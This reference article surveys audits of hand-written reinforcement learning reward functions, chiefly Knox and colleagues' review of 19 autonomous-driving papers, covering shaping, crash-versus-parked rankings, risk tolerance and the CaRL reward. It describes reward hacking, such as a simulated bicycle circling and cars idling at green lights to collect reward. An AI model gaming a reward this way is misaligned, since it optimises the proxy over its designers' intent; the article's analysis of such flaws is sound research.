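# Empirical audits of hand-written reward functions in published reinforcement learning research

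## Reward functions as code, and what can be wrong with them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number it receives after each action. Engineers have used this method to train game players, walking robots, simulated cars and language models. In much of this work, a researcher writes the reward function, a short piece of ordinary code that calculates the reward. That code defines the task, so if it rewards bad driving, even a flawless learning algorithm will produce bad driving. Yet Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the field's standard textbook spends only four paragraphs on how to write a reward function when no ready-made measure of performance exists. A small number of studies have since looked for mistakes by examining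 the code and the people who write it.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), the agent picks an action such as steering or braking, and a new state follows. The reward function takes the old state, the action and the new state and returns one number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes that policy. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as a single drive or game. An episode ends when a termination condition holds, such as the car arriving, crashing or running out of time.

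The agent does not try to maximise the reward at any one step. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Often researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

Small differences in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%. Both values appear in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined, with steps of a tenth of a second, so 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. Researchers don't agree on whether the discount factor belongs to the task or to the learning method. It is formally part of the task, but in practice researchers tend to pick whatever value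 helps the algorithm learn. For that reason, Knox and colleagues leave it out when they judge what behavior a reward function for an episodic task encourages.

Termination conditions deserve the same attention as rewards. Suppose that every step gives the agent a reward of −0.2, and that a crash gives −10 and ends the episode. An agent that has not yet found its destination then does better to crash at once than to wander for a hundred steps, which would give it a total of −20, even though neither penalty looks unreasonable by itself.

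A reward is sparse if it is zero nearly everywhere, for instance 1 on arrival and 0 at all other times. It is dense if most steps yield an informative number. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) starts from a mismatch between what designers care about and what agents can easily learn from. The task metric, which measures what the designer cares about, often records only success or failure, so a reward that matches it exactly is sparse. Agents find sparse rewards hard to learn from because an untrained agent may never reach the one event that is rewarded. Designers therefore write a dense substitute and hope that it is equivalent.

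### Shaping, and when it is safe

Shaping is reward added to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome. The textbooks advise against it, and Knox and colleagues summarize this advice as a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Breaking the rule is very tempting because hints speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns.

In a classic example of a faulty reward function, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a row of states in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move in the right direction earns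 an extra 3, a move forward and a move back together give +1 instead of −2. An agent with unlimited time can then collect more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. Then, for a step from state s to state s′, add the shaping reward

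F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it, so over an episode everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. In Klassen's row of states, a move back now loses the 3 that the move forward gained, so the round trip earns a total of −2, the same as without shaping. Single steps in a loop may still earn positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

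Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form does not change which policies are best. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward carries the same guarantee. The theory is much less informative about how quickly an agent finds those policies.

There is a catch at the end of an episode, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out. For an episode of N steps, the cancellation leaves

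shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence the starting state s₀, so that term does no harm, but the agent can influence s_N, the state in which the episode ends. Grześ gives the example of an agent one step away from two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000; the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping, it compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ and wrongly chooses the first for any γ above about 0.1. The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which takes one line of code that is easy to forget.

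### A small driving reward

Here is a reward function for a simulated car, in Python-like code.

```python
def reward(prev, now):
    r = 1.0 * (now.route_pos - prev.route_pos)   # metres of progress
    if now.collided:
        r = r - 100.0                            # collision
    r = r - 0.1 * abs(now.lane_offset)           # metres from lane centre
    return r
```

The function is invented, but published reward functions have similar parts. Knox and colleagues describe the rewards of ten driving papers in detail. The one published with CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator, adds 1 per metre of progress along the route. Another, for a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. Several papers penalise distance from the centre of the lane. Each of the three lines in the invented function is a reward term, and the number in front of a term (1.0, 100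 or 0.1) is its weight.

Computing returns shows which behaviour the function favours. Assume a 1,000-metre route, ten steps per second, no discount, and episodes that end on arrival, on collision or when time runs out. A clean drive down the middle of the lane earns 1,000. If the same drive ends in a collision halfway, it earns 500 − 100 = 400. A car that never leaves its parking space earns 0, so the function ranks driving half the route and crashing well above staying parked.

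### Four places where a flaw can sit

This reference separates four places where a reward function can go wrong: which outcomes it counts, how it weights them, the code that computes it, and the published record of it. The grouping is original to this reference, and studies of reward functions use other headings, such as the eight sanity checks of Knox and colleagues.

The driving reward has no term for red lights or passenger comfort. Leaving an outcome out amounts to giving it no value, so a car trained on this code gains nothing by braking gently. The lane term has the opposite defect because it includes something nobody wants for its own sake. Keeping to the centre usually goes with good driving, but not when the car has to get round a cyclist. The term is also an unsafe form of shaping, because a car that drifts out and comes back is penalised for every step outside and recovers nothing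 when it returns.

The progress term is harder to judge. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both average 500 metres of progress. Knox and colleagues, who raise this case, would rather have the second car for their own commutes, and most people would surely agree. If arriving is what counts, paying by the metre is shaping too. One can even write it in the safe form, with the metres covered so far as the potential. With no discount, the shaping reward is then 1 per metre, just as in the code, until the final step, where the potential drops to zero and the agent has to give all the metres back. The code above never asks for them back, which is how the car that crashed got to keep its 500. (A designer who did ask for them back would also have to add a reward for arriving, or there would be nothing left to drive for.)

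A reward function may value the right things but weight them wrongly. In the example, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for 100 metres of progress. Any penalty above 500 would make crashing halfway score lower than staying parked, but even a much larger penalty can be too lenient. With a penalty of 10,000, driving still has a higher average return than staying parked as long as fewer than about one trip in ten ends in such a crash. No one would guess this from reading "−10,000 for a collision", which looks severe until the returns are calculated over whole episodes. Weights are also hard to set because the terms have different units, and there is no obvious way to convert between a metre of road and a damaged car.

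The code may also compute something other than what its author intended, even when the formula the author would print in a paper is correct. Suppose `lane_offset` is negative to the left of the centre and the author forgets `abs`. The penalty then becomes a reward for driving on the left, and a car 1.5 metres left of centre receives an extra 1.5 every second. Or suppose `prev` still holds the last state of the previous episode when a new one begins. A car that has just finished the route and gone back to the start then receives −1,000 on its first step, whatever it does. The simulator may also reset the car after a crash before it calls the reward function, so `collided` is never true and the penalty never applies.

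Readers can know what task an agent faced only if the published record gives the whole problem specification: the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step. The time step matters because the lane term subtracts reward at every step, while the progress term adds reward for every metre travelled. A car that spends ten seconds one metre off centre loses 10 if there are ten steps per second, but 2.5 if each step lasts 0.4 seconds, and its reward for progress is the same in both cases. Two laboratories could therefore run identical reward code and set different tasks. Gaps in the published record harm anyone who tries to repeat the work, compare another algorithm on it, or check it.

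The four are not always easy to tell apart. If the progress line were `max(0, now.route_pos - prev.route_pos)`, reversing would not be penalized, and the car could collect unlimited reward by rolling back and forth, as with the bicycle's reward. If the author did not want to punish a car for backing out of a tight spot, the mistake is about what to value. If the author copied the line from another project without noticing the `max`, the mistake is in the code. The function is identical in both cases, so one has to ask the author which mistake it was.

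Still, sorting the errors by type is useful because they have different remedies. Unit tests can catch a missing `abs`. A language that restricts what an author may write might make some slips impossible, but the author would still have to choose the right penalty for a collision.

Reward hacking is the usual name for behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended. It is a symptom rather than a fifth kind of flaw, since bad values, bad weights and bad code can all cause it. Knox and colleagues reasonably object to the term because it implies the agent is at fault, even though the agent correctly optimised a flawed function.

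### What counts as an audit

Here, an audit is a study that uses a stated method to examine hand-written reward functions or how people write them. This excludes single anecdotes, such as the bicycle example, because they show that a kind of failure can happen but not how often it does. It also excludes systems that learn a reward from human judgements or demonstrations, since they have no hand-written rule to inspect.

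Researchers audit reward functions in several ways. Some read published papers and work out what the rewards imply; Knox and colleagues did this for 19 papers on driving, and wrote to authors for details that the papers left out. Others survey experts, observe them at work, or run controlled experiments that change the reward but keep the task fixed; Booth and colleagues did all three. Software engineers collect bug reports and classify the faults. Researchers can also compare successive versions of a benchmark, a standard task for comparing algorithms, to see which rewards its maintainers had to change. For language models, a checking program often determines the reward, and auditors can test that program. A close reading can show what a reward function implies, but not whether any agent would learn to exploit it. An experiment can show that, though usually in a task much smaller than the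 ones people care about. Bug reports cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

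## An audit of 19 papers on autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues published their audit in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Four of the five authors worked for Bosch, a large supplier of car parts. The team set out eight checks for reward functions in general, most of which need only pen and paper, and then applied them to published research on self-driving cars. They say they admire much of that research and do not mean to condemn it.

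### Which papers they read

The auditors collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving in leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They found 13 and added six from respected venues devoted to driving. All 19 date from 2017 to 2020. The sample is not random, but it favours the field's most carefully refereed work, so weak venues cannot explain the flaws.

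They then named ten of the 19 as "focus papers", a choice they call arbitrary, and tried to establish every detail of each task, mostly by writing to the papers' authors. They stopped at ten because the patterns were so consistent. An appendix presents the ten reward functions in a standard format and marks which facts came from correspondence.

The ten papers cover different kinds of driving. Dosovitskiy et al. introduced the CARLA simulator, and Liang et al. (the CIRL system), Toromanoff et al. and Wang et al. used its simulated towns. Chen et al. worked on a roundabout. Cai et al. built LeTS-Drive, which steers through crowds of pedestrians. Isele et al. studied crossings where the car's view may be blocked, Min et al. highway driving, and Huegle et al. lane changes. Jaritz et al. trained a car in a racing game.

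### The eight checks

| Check | A reward function fails if | Failure is a |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | it rewards a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee or good argument that this is harmless | flaw |
| Preference ordering | it ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | flaw |
| Risk tolerance | it accepts more risk than people would | flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | trained agents behave badly in a way that earns them reward | flaw |
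| Missing terms | an outcome that matters has no term | flaw |
| Redundant terms | two terms measure the same outcome | warning |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer tuned it by watching agents train | warning |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the problem specification | warning |

A warning is a possible problem that deserves a closer look. In a 2022 preprint, Knox and colleagues counted four flaws and four warnings, with missing terms among the warnings. The journal version counts missing terms as a flaw instead and adds a result for them, which is the weakest in the audit.

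### Shaping in 13 of the 19

In the shaping check, an auditor first decides whether the reward function contains shaping. If it does, the designers need either a method with a known guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or a persuasive argument that their own method is safe.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers shaped the reward, and thought that 2 more arguably did. One function penalises changing lanes, another rewards overtaking, a third penalises any steering away from straight ahead, and a fourth penalises having the turn signal on. Each of these can encourage bad driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who starts acting unpredictably at the roadside.

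Legitimate reward terms can also conflict with good driving. A term for saving fuel discourages hard acceleration, which a car sometimes needs to avoid a collision. The auditors respond that fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, an agent that burns extra fuel to avoid a collision has made a good trade, and one that optimises harder will make more such trades. But driving 30 centimetres off the centre line harms nobody, so an agent that optimises harder for staying centred may do so at the expense of outcomes that matter.

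The count of 13 rests on judgement, as the auditors admit, and their judgements are not entirely consistent. They class one paper as arguable because its reward for keeping right fits the traffic law of some US states. Yet they class the penalties in CARLA and CIRL for overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping, although driving on the wrong side is generally illegal and they list obeying the law among the outcomes that a driving reward should measure. Reclassifying these penalties would not change the count, because both reward functions have other terms that look like shaping. CARLA's rewards gaining speed, and CIRL's penalises steering angles that its designers thought wrong for the current command. The auditors accept progress as an outcome, but a stricter reader could raise the count by treating rewards for every metre of progress as shaping.

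(CARLA's oncoming-lane term is odd for another reason. It charges 2 for the *change* in how much of the car overlaps the other lane. A car that crosses over loses 2 and gets the 2 back when it returns. If it stays on the wrong side for the next 900 metres, it loses nothing more.)

The auditors' next findings depend less on classification. Eight of the 13 were focus papers. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policies unchanged. Only two acknowledged shaping, and of those, only Jaritz and colleagues described its harm. Their cars missed the best trajectories partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Five of the eight did not report returns and judged their cars by other measures. If such a paper reports frequent collisions, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward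 or maximised a reward that penalises collisions too lightly.

### A crash or a parked car

To check preference ordering, the auditors looked for two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. They presumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

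The comparison is possible for nine of the ten focus papers. The exception is Huegle and colleagues' paper, because a collision appears to be impossible in its task. The auditors added up the rewards without a discount, and did not train or simulate anything. They assumed that the car incurs no needless penalties before it crashes, took speeds and times from each paper's results where they could, and used a 1 km route where a paper gave no length.

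| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Full drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min and colleagues | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
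| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine functions rank the crash above the parked car. (One entry in the table corrects a slip. The audit prints −515.71 for the crash in LeTS-Drive, which is what the formula gives if the car hits something at zero speed. At the speed the auditors assume, it gives about −2,342, and their later results agree with that figure.)

An explicit collision penalty can be too small to outweigh the reward for driving. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h at every time step, ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car gains 100 in under two tenths of a second. The auditors add a further penalty of 1,000 for a second spent in the oncoming lane, but the total of 1,100 is still less than the reward for two seconds of driving at that speed.

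CARLA's reward function gives collision damage a weight of 0.00002, and the audit records damage as a number between 0 and 1. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward by only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The code may have measured damage on a scale with much larger numbers, but even then a crash would have to score about 25 million before the function ranked it below staying parked.

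Wang and colleagues' reward function gives a car that crashes in its first second a higher score than one that stays parked. The parked car is penalized for missing its desired speed for six minutes and ends with a score of −3,711, while the penalty for the crash itself is only 50.

All nine functions rank the full drive above the crash, so an agent that can drive cleanly has an incentive to do so. The ordering matters for an agent that can't, perhaps because it is early in training or the traffic is too difficult, and that must therefore choose between a risky trip and no trip.

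The auditors ignored discounting, although eight of the nine teams trained with a discount factor below 1. Repeating the sums with each team's own discount factor changes the numbers a great deal but does not change any of the nine rankings.

If anything, leaving out the discount flatters a reward function, because a discount shrinks penalties that lie far ahead. Take the invented driving reward from the previous section on a 1 km route, ignoring the lane term, and raise the collision penalty from 100 to 1,000. Undiscounted, a crash halfway now returns 500 − 1,000 = −500, which is properly worse than the parked car's 0. Now let the car drive at 10 metres per second with γ = 0.99. Seen from the start of the trip, the 500 metres are worth about 99 and the crash, some 500 steps away, costs less than 7. The crash is ahead again. (The same agent would still brake a moment before the impact, when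 the penalty is close.)

The second decision is to include a paper by Jaritz and colleagues that uses a racing game. The auditors acknowledge that real-world safety standards make little sense there. Without that paper, six of the eight remaining reward functions rank the crash higher.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

LeTS-Drive and Isele et al. pass that test, but it only covers crashes that are certain to happen. People deciding whether to drive in a snowstorm weigh the chance of a crash. The risk-tolerance check therefore measures how likely a crash can be before the reward function favours staying parked.

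The method comes from utility theory. If a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than a full drive, then some gamble between the crash and the full drive is exactly as good as staying parked. Call the probability of the full drive in that gamble p. It solves

G(parked) = p × G(full drive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This p is the indifference point. Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance, which is easier to judge. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) full drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers half a route, so

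km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

For Isele and colleagues, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car drives more than 0.11 km per crash. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.962 and the distance is 1.02 km per crash.

To put these distances in proportion, the auditors turned to crash records. According to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 have 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. The auditors divided this distance by 37, an estimate by Peck and colleagues of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk. A drunk 16- or 17-year-old then crashes about once every 3,000 km. None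 of the nine reward functions requires driving that safe. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, still scores driving above staying parked for a car that crashes some 3,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (The audit says 2,000 times, but the figures it cites give the higher number.)

The comparison uses a drunk teenager because the law offers rough bounds on an unknown quantity, the crash rate at which society would be indifferent between a trip and no trip. People's actual crash rate isn't a good estimate of this rate, because most driving is presumably well worth its risks. But the law lets sober 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk ones, so the indifference point plausibly lies somewhere between 3,000 and 112,000 km per crash.

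The two distances on the other side of the comparison are rough. In LeTS-Drive, the car moves at about walking pace through pedestrians on maps 40 metres across, so a kilometre there is not equivalent to a kilometre of ordinary road. Isele and colleagues' figure of 0.11 km assumes a time limit of 20 seconds. A parked car loses 0.01 at every step, so its return falls as the limit grows. In the scenarios with blocked views the limit is 60 seconds, which lowers the threshold to about 0.05 km if everything else is unchanged. Neither problem comes close to accounting for a gap of several thousandfold.

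Applying the calculation to the invented driving reward shows what closing it would take. With a penalty of 1,000, the returns on the 1 km route are 1,000 for a full drive, −500 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked:

0 = 1,000p − 500(1 − p), so p = 1/3

km per crash = (1/2 + 0.5) × 1 = 1

For any larger penalty P, the crash returns 500 − P, and

p/(1 − p) = (P − 500)/1,000

km per crash = (P − 500)/1,000 + 0.5 = P/1,000

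The 500s cancel, so the answer is the same for a route of any length. The function gives a reward of 1 per metre whether or not the car crashes, so driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the number of metres between crashes equals the penalty. If driving should be worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, or 10⁹ metres, the penalty must be 10⁹. Drivers in their sixties, the safest group in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's figures, average about 668,000 km per crash, so this standard is demanding but not absurd. The bounds drawn from the law imply penalties between 3 million and 112 million, while the original function's penalty is 100.

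Few people would arrive at such numbers by intuition. Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term in money, so that the terms add up without arbitrary weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure officials can use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Implausible weights are also easier to notice in money. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, a penalty of 10⁹ is equivalent to $1 million per crash. That is high for a dented bumper and far too low for a death, so a single collision term probably cannot be right for both.

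### Do heavy penalties stop a car from learning?

Knox and colleagues raise an objection to their own check, based on a real problem in training. An agent crashes constantly when it starts learning. If the penalty for each crash is very large, driving with its current policy may score worse than staying still, and the agent may learn never to move.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, explain how an agent can end up frozen on the road. An agent that acts at random hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal, so nearly all its early experience is negative. Its estimates of future reward become too low, and it becomes less likely to take actions such as accelerating. In their experiments, the penalty for a collision was only 0.75, and the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

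They note that one way to avoid this pessimism is to make the agent explore enough to get some positive reward early on. Another is to drop the penalty and remove an agent when it collides, so that it can never collect the reward for arriving. But this also makes the agent more tolerant of risk. A crash now returns 0, the same as staying parked, so driving is the better choice whenever there is any chance of arriving, however slim.

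Knox and colleagues reply that this objection confuses the task with the way of learning it. How large the penalty can be before the agent freezes depends on how well the agent currently drives, but how bad a crash is does not. They suggest setting the true penalty according to acceptable risk, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and once it ends, the best policies are those of the true reward. They also mention starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, but they did not test either idea.

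Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) later tried something similar in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*. They multiplied their penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a factor that rose from 1 to 2.69 during training, while the reward for progress gradually fell to zero. Their agents succeeded in 96.3% of trials on real highway scenarios, compared with 83.9% for a version without this schedule. That version also lacked a second schedule, which made the traffic denser over time, so the result does not show how much the rising penalties contributed. The final collision penalty is also small. Counting only the goal and collision terms, arriving is worth up to 3.3 at the end of training and a crash is penalized by 2.69, so a car that arrives on 45% of trips and crashes on the rest can average about zero reward.

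The evidence from Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, is more indirect. They trained a car in CARLA in five stages, each with longer routes and tighter constraints, and gradually shifted the reward weights from progress towards safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The car reached its goal in all 20 test drives at the hardest stage. Removing both the stages and the shifting weights cut success to 55%, and removing either one alone also hurt performance. But the shifting weights don't cover collisions, which are handled separately, so this result supports gradual schedules in general rather than a rising crash penalty. They also cap the reward at any ordinary step at plus or minus 10 to keep large values from destabilising training, which suggests how far a penalty of 10⁹ is from current practice. Raising penalties gradually is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't show whether an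 agent could follow such a schedule into the millions.

### Loopholes and missing terms

To check for loopholes, the auditor looks for undesirable behaviour that a trained agent repeats. The auditor then takes a drive that shows this behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compares the returns of the two drives. A higher return for the original suggests a loophole in the reward function.

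Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers like the one that led a bicycle to ride in circles. The nearest case was the car of Jaritz and colleagues, which kept to the middle of the track. The auditors suspect that trial and error removed worse loopholes, since a designer who sees a car going round in circles will change the reward before publishing it. They also list trial-and-error design as a warning sign, so a practice they warn against may have prevented the worst failures.

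*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand whether a reward function encourages undesired behaviour. It calls for automatic tools, perhaps beginning with software that generates dangerous traffic situations. The objection applies to the loophole check, which can only catch behaviour that some agent has already learned. It applies less to the crash comparison and the risk calculation, which revealed flaws in most of the functions with a few lines of arithmetic.

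To check for missing terms, the auditors used their own list of everything a driving reward should contain: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. They judged that all ten focus papers lack at least one of these. The papers most often included time, collisions and progress, and Isele and colleagues used little else.

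This result deserves less weight than the others. The auditors assumed the list for the sake of analysis, and they call the exercise highly subjective. LeTS-Drive, for instance, penalises acceleration and time, which together might count as a measure of fuel use. The bigger problem is that every paper fails the check, so it cannot distinguish careful designs from careless ones. A study of how to cross one junction hardly needs a term for tyre wear. The check is useful to a company about to put cars on the road, which does need to consider everything on the list.

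### The three warnings

Redundant terms can count an outcome twice without anyone noticing. The auditors' example is a function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills, both of which cover damage to the car. The designer has to split these into parts that don't overlap rather than delete one, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues don't say how many driving papers have this problem.

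They do have a count for incomplete descriptions: among the focus papers, only the one on CIRL gave the whole problem specification.

The remaining warning concerns trial-and-error design. Eight of the ten teams told the auditors how they had arrived at their reward function, and all eight described a similar process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until the car drove acceptably. This evidence comes from only eight teams recalling their own work, but they had no obvious reason to invent this account.

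The auditors object partly on principle, because they think a researcher should not adjust the problem to suit a candidate solution. They also warn of reward overfitting, in which a reward tuned while watching one algorithm train briefly may work poorly with a different algorithm or a longer run. If the researcher then compares several algorithms on that reward, the one used during tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues offered these as predictions and knew of no research on them at the time. Booth and colleagues later ran the experiments.

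They do allow trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune shaping terms this way if they are kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the learning method. A designer also has good reason to change the reward if watching an agent teaches them something new about good driving, for example if they see a simulated car brake safely but alarmingly late and realise that passengers would hate it.

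## Reviews of reward functions in later driving work and in other fields

The driving papers in the audit date from 2017 to 2020. Driving agents have improved a great deal since then, and their rewards might have too. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the eight checks on newer papers, in driving or elsewhere. Researchers have mostly written reviews that sort reward terms into categories without testing them, and a few have compared rewards in simulation. Readers can run some of the checks themselves on any reward whose numbers are published.

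### Driving rewards since the audit

The nearest thing to a successor is *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2024. It gives no count of the papers it covers and no rule for choosing them, but it discusses about 29 hand-written rewards. Five of these come from the ten focus papers of Knox and colleagues, and only nine are from after 2020, so the review partly re-examines the same work.

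The reviewers split each reward into terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and they found no industry standard that defines any of the four in a form a reward could use. About a dozen papers give every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumps something at low speed or hits a pedestrian at high speed. Nine have no comfort term. Some reward speed or distance regardless of whether the car is heading for its destination. The reviewers also fault the field for ignoring fuel and other costs, and they found no reward that adapts to context, such as weather or road type.

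The reviewers mainly criticise how designers combine reward terms. Thirteen papers add the terms directly, and nine first multiply them by hand-tuned weights. The reviewers object that plain addition gives safety the same weight as progress, which is wrong because the size of a penalty acts as its weight. CIRL, one of the thirteen, does penalise collisions too lightly, but finding that out takes a calculation of returns, which the reviewers don't do. They also don't run the eight checks or train an agent.

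*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also catalogues reward terms. It sorts those from papers that use the CARLA simulator by purpose and by whether they are sparse or dense, to help designers choose among them. One is a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive until the episode ends.

Individual papers from 2026 still repeat earlier reward design practices. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that adds four terms: distance covered along the lane, speed, distance from the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty. Knox and colleagues class terms like the third as shaping. The first two overlap, since distance is speed multiplied by time. Suppose a car drives 1 km at ten steps per second, and the speed term gives 1 per step at 80 km/h and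 0.5 at 40 km/h. The drive takes 450 steps at the higher speed and 900 at the lower, so the speed term adds up to 450 in both cases. Without a discount, the speed term therefore rewards distance a second time and gives no advantage to driving faster.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two identical networks on the same driving task, one with a simple reward and one with a many-term reward. The collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the many-term reward. A crash is presumably equally bad in both, so the coefficient must depend on the other terms in the reward.

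Designers can also make a reward too cautious. *DriveMind* (2025) used several older rewards for comparison, including one that only penalises collisions. Cars trained on it with one common algorithm barely moved, as expected, since standing still earns the maximum reward of 0.

### CaRL, a reward with one source of income

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) set out to replace the many-term reward altogether, mainly the one used by Roach, a well-known driving system from 2021. Roach uses hand-written rules to compute a desired speed, position and heading, and rewards the car for staying close to them. The car therefore learns to drive poorly if the rules are poor.

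Roach's reward also has a loophole. A car standing at a red light is at exactly the desired speed, zero, so it earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that early in training, some cars learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. Most later stopped doing this, but even trained cars slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to arrive after it turned red. Knox and colleagues had found no loophole this clear in the driving papers they reviewed.

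CaRL's reward for a time step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step, so the car can earn at most 100 over the whole route, however long it takes. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car does something undesirable. The speeding factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, and the lane-position factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking. On a 1 km route, a step that covers one metre earns 0.1, but a car that is 4 km/h over the limit and halfway to the marking earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Serious failures, such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. Colliding or running a red light also incurs a final penalty T of 1.

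To compare the two rewards, the team trained cars with the same algorithm for 10 million time steps and measured CARLA's driving score. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps used in each policy update.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
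|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's older reward performed better with small batches, which may be why designers came to prefer rewards with many shaping terms. With large batches, cars trained on it got stuck on many routes, where they received the maximum reward for position and heading while standing still.

Large batches make it practical to train on far more data. After 300 million steps, CaRL reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive, another system with a many-term reward. A planner made of hand-written rules still did best, with 73. The 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach overstates the reward's contribution, because Roach trained on a thirtieth of the data with its original, weaker settings. With equal data and the better batch size for each, the scores are 38 and 34. The argument for the simple reward is therefore that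 it allowed the scaling, and the evidence for this comes from only one complex reward at two batch sizes.

Adding reward terms is not always worse than multiplying them. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100. A variant that added the terms for comfort, speeding and near-collisions instead of multiplying them scored 93.9, although it also trained on twice as much data. nuPlan's own score is partly a weighted sum, and the variant used the same weights. The same approach did badly in early tests on CARLA because the cars again learned not to drive.

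Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit in CaRL but don't report running its checks on their reward. The reward has a bounded total and gives no bonus for standing at lights, which are both clear improvements. They intended it to specify what the car should do and not how, but the lane-centre factor breaks that rule. They kept the factor because cars trained without it ignored lanes.

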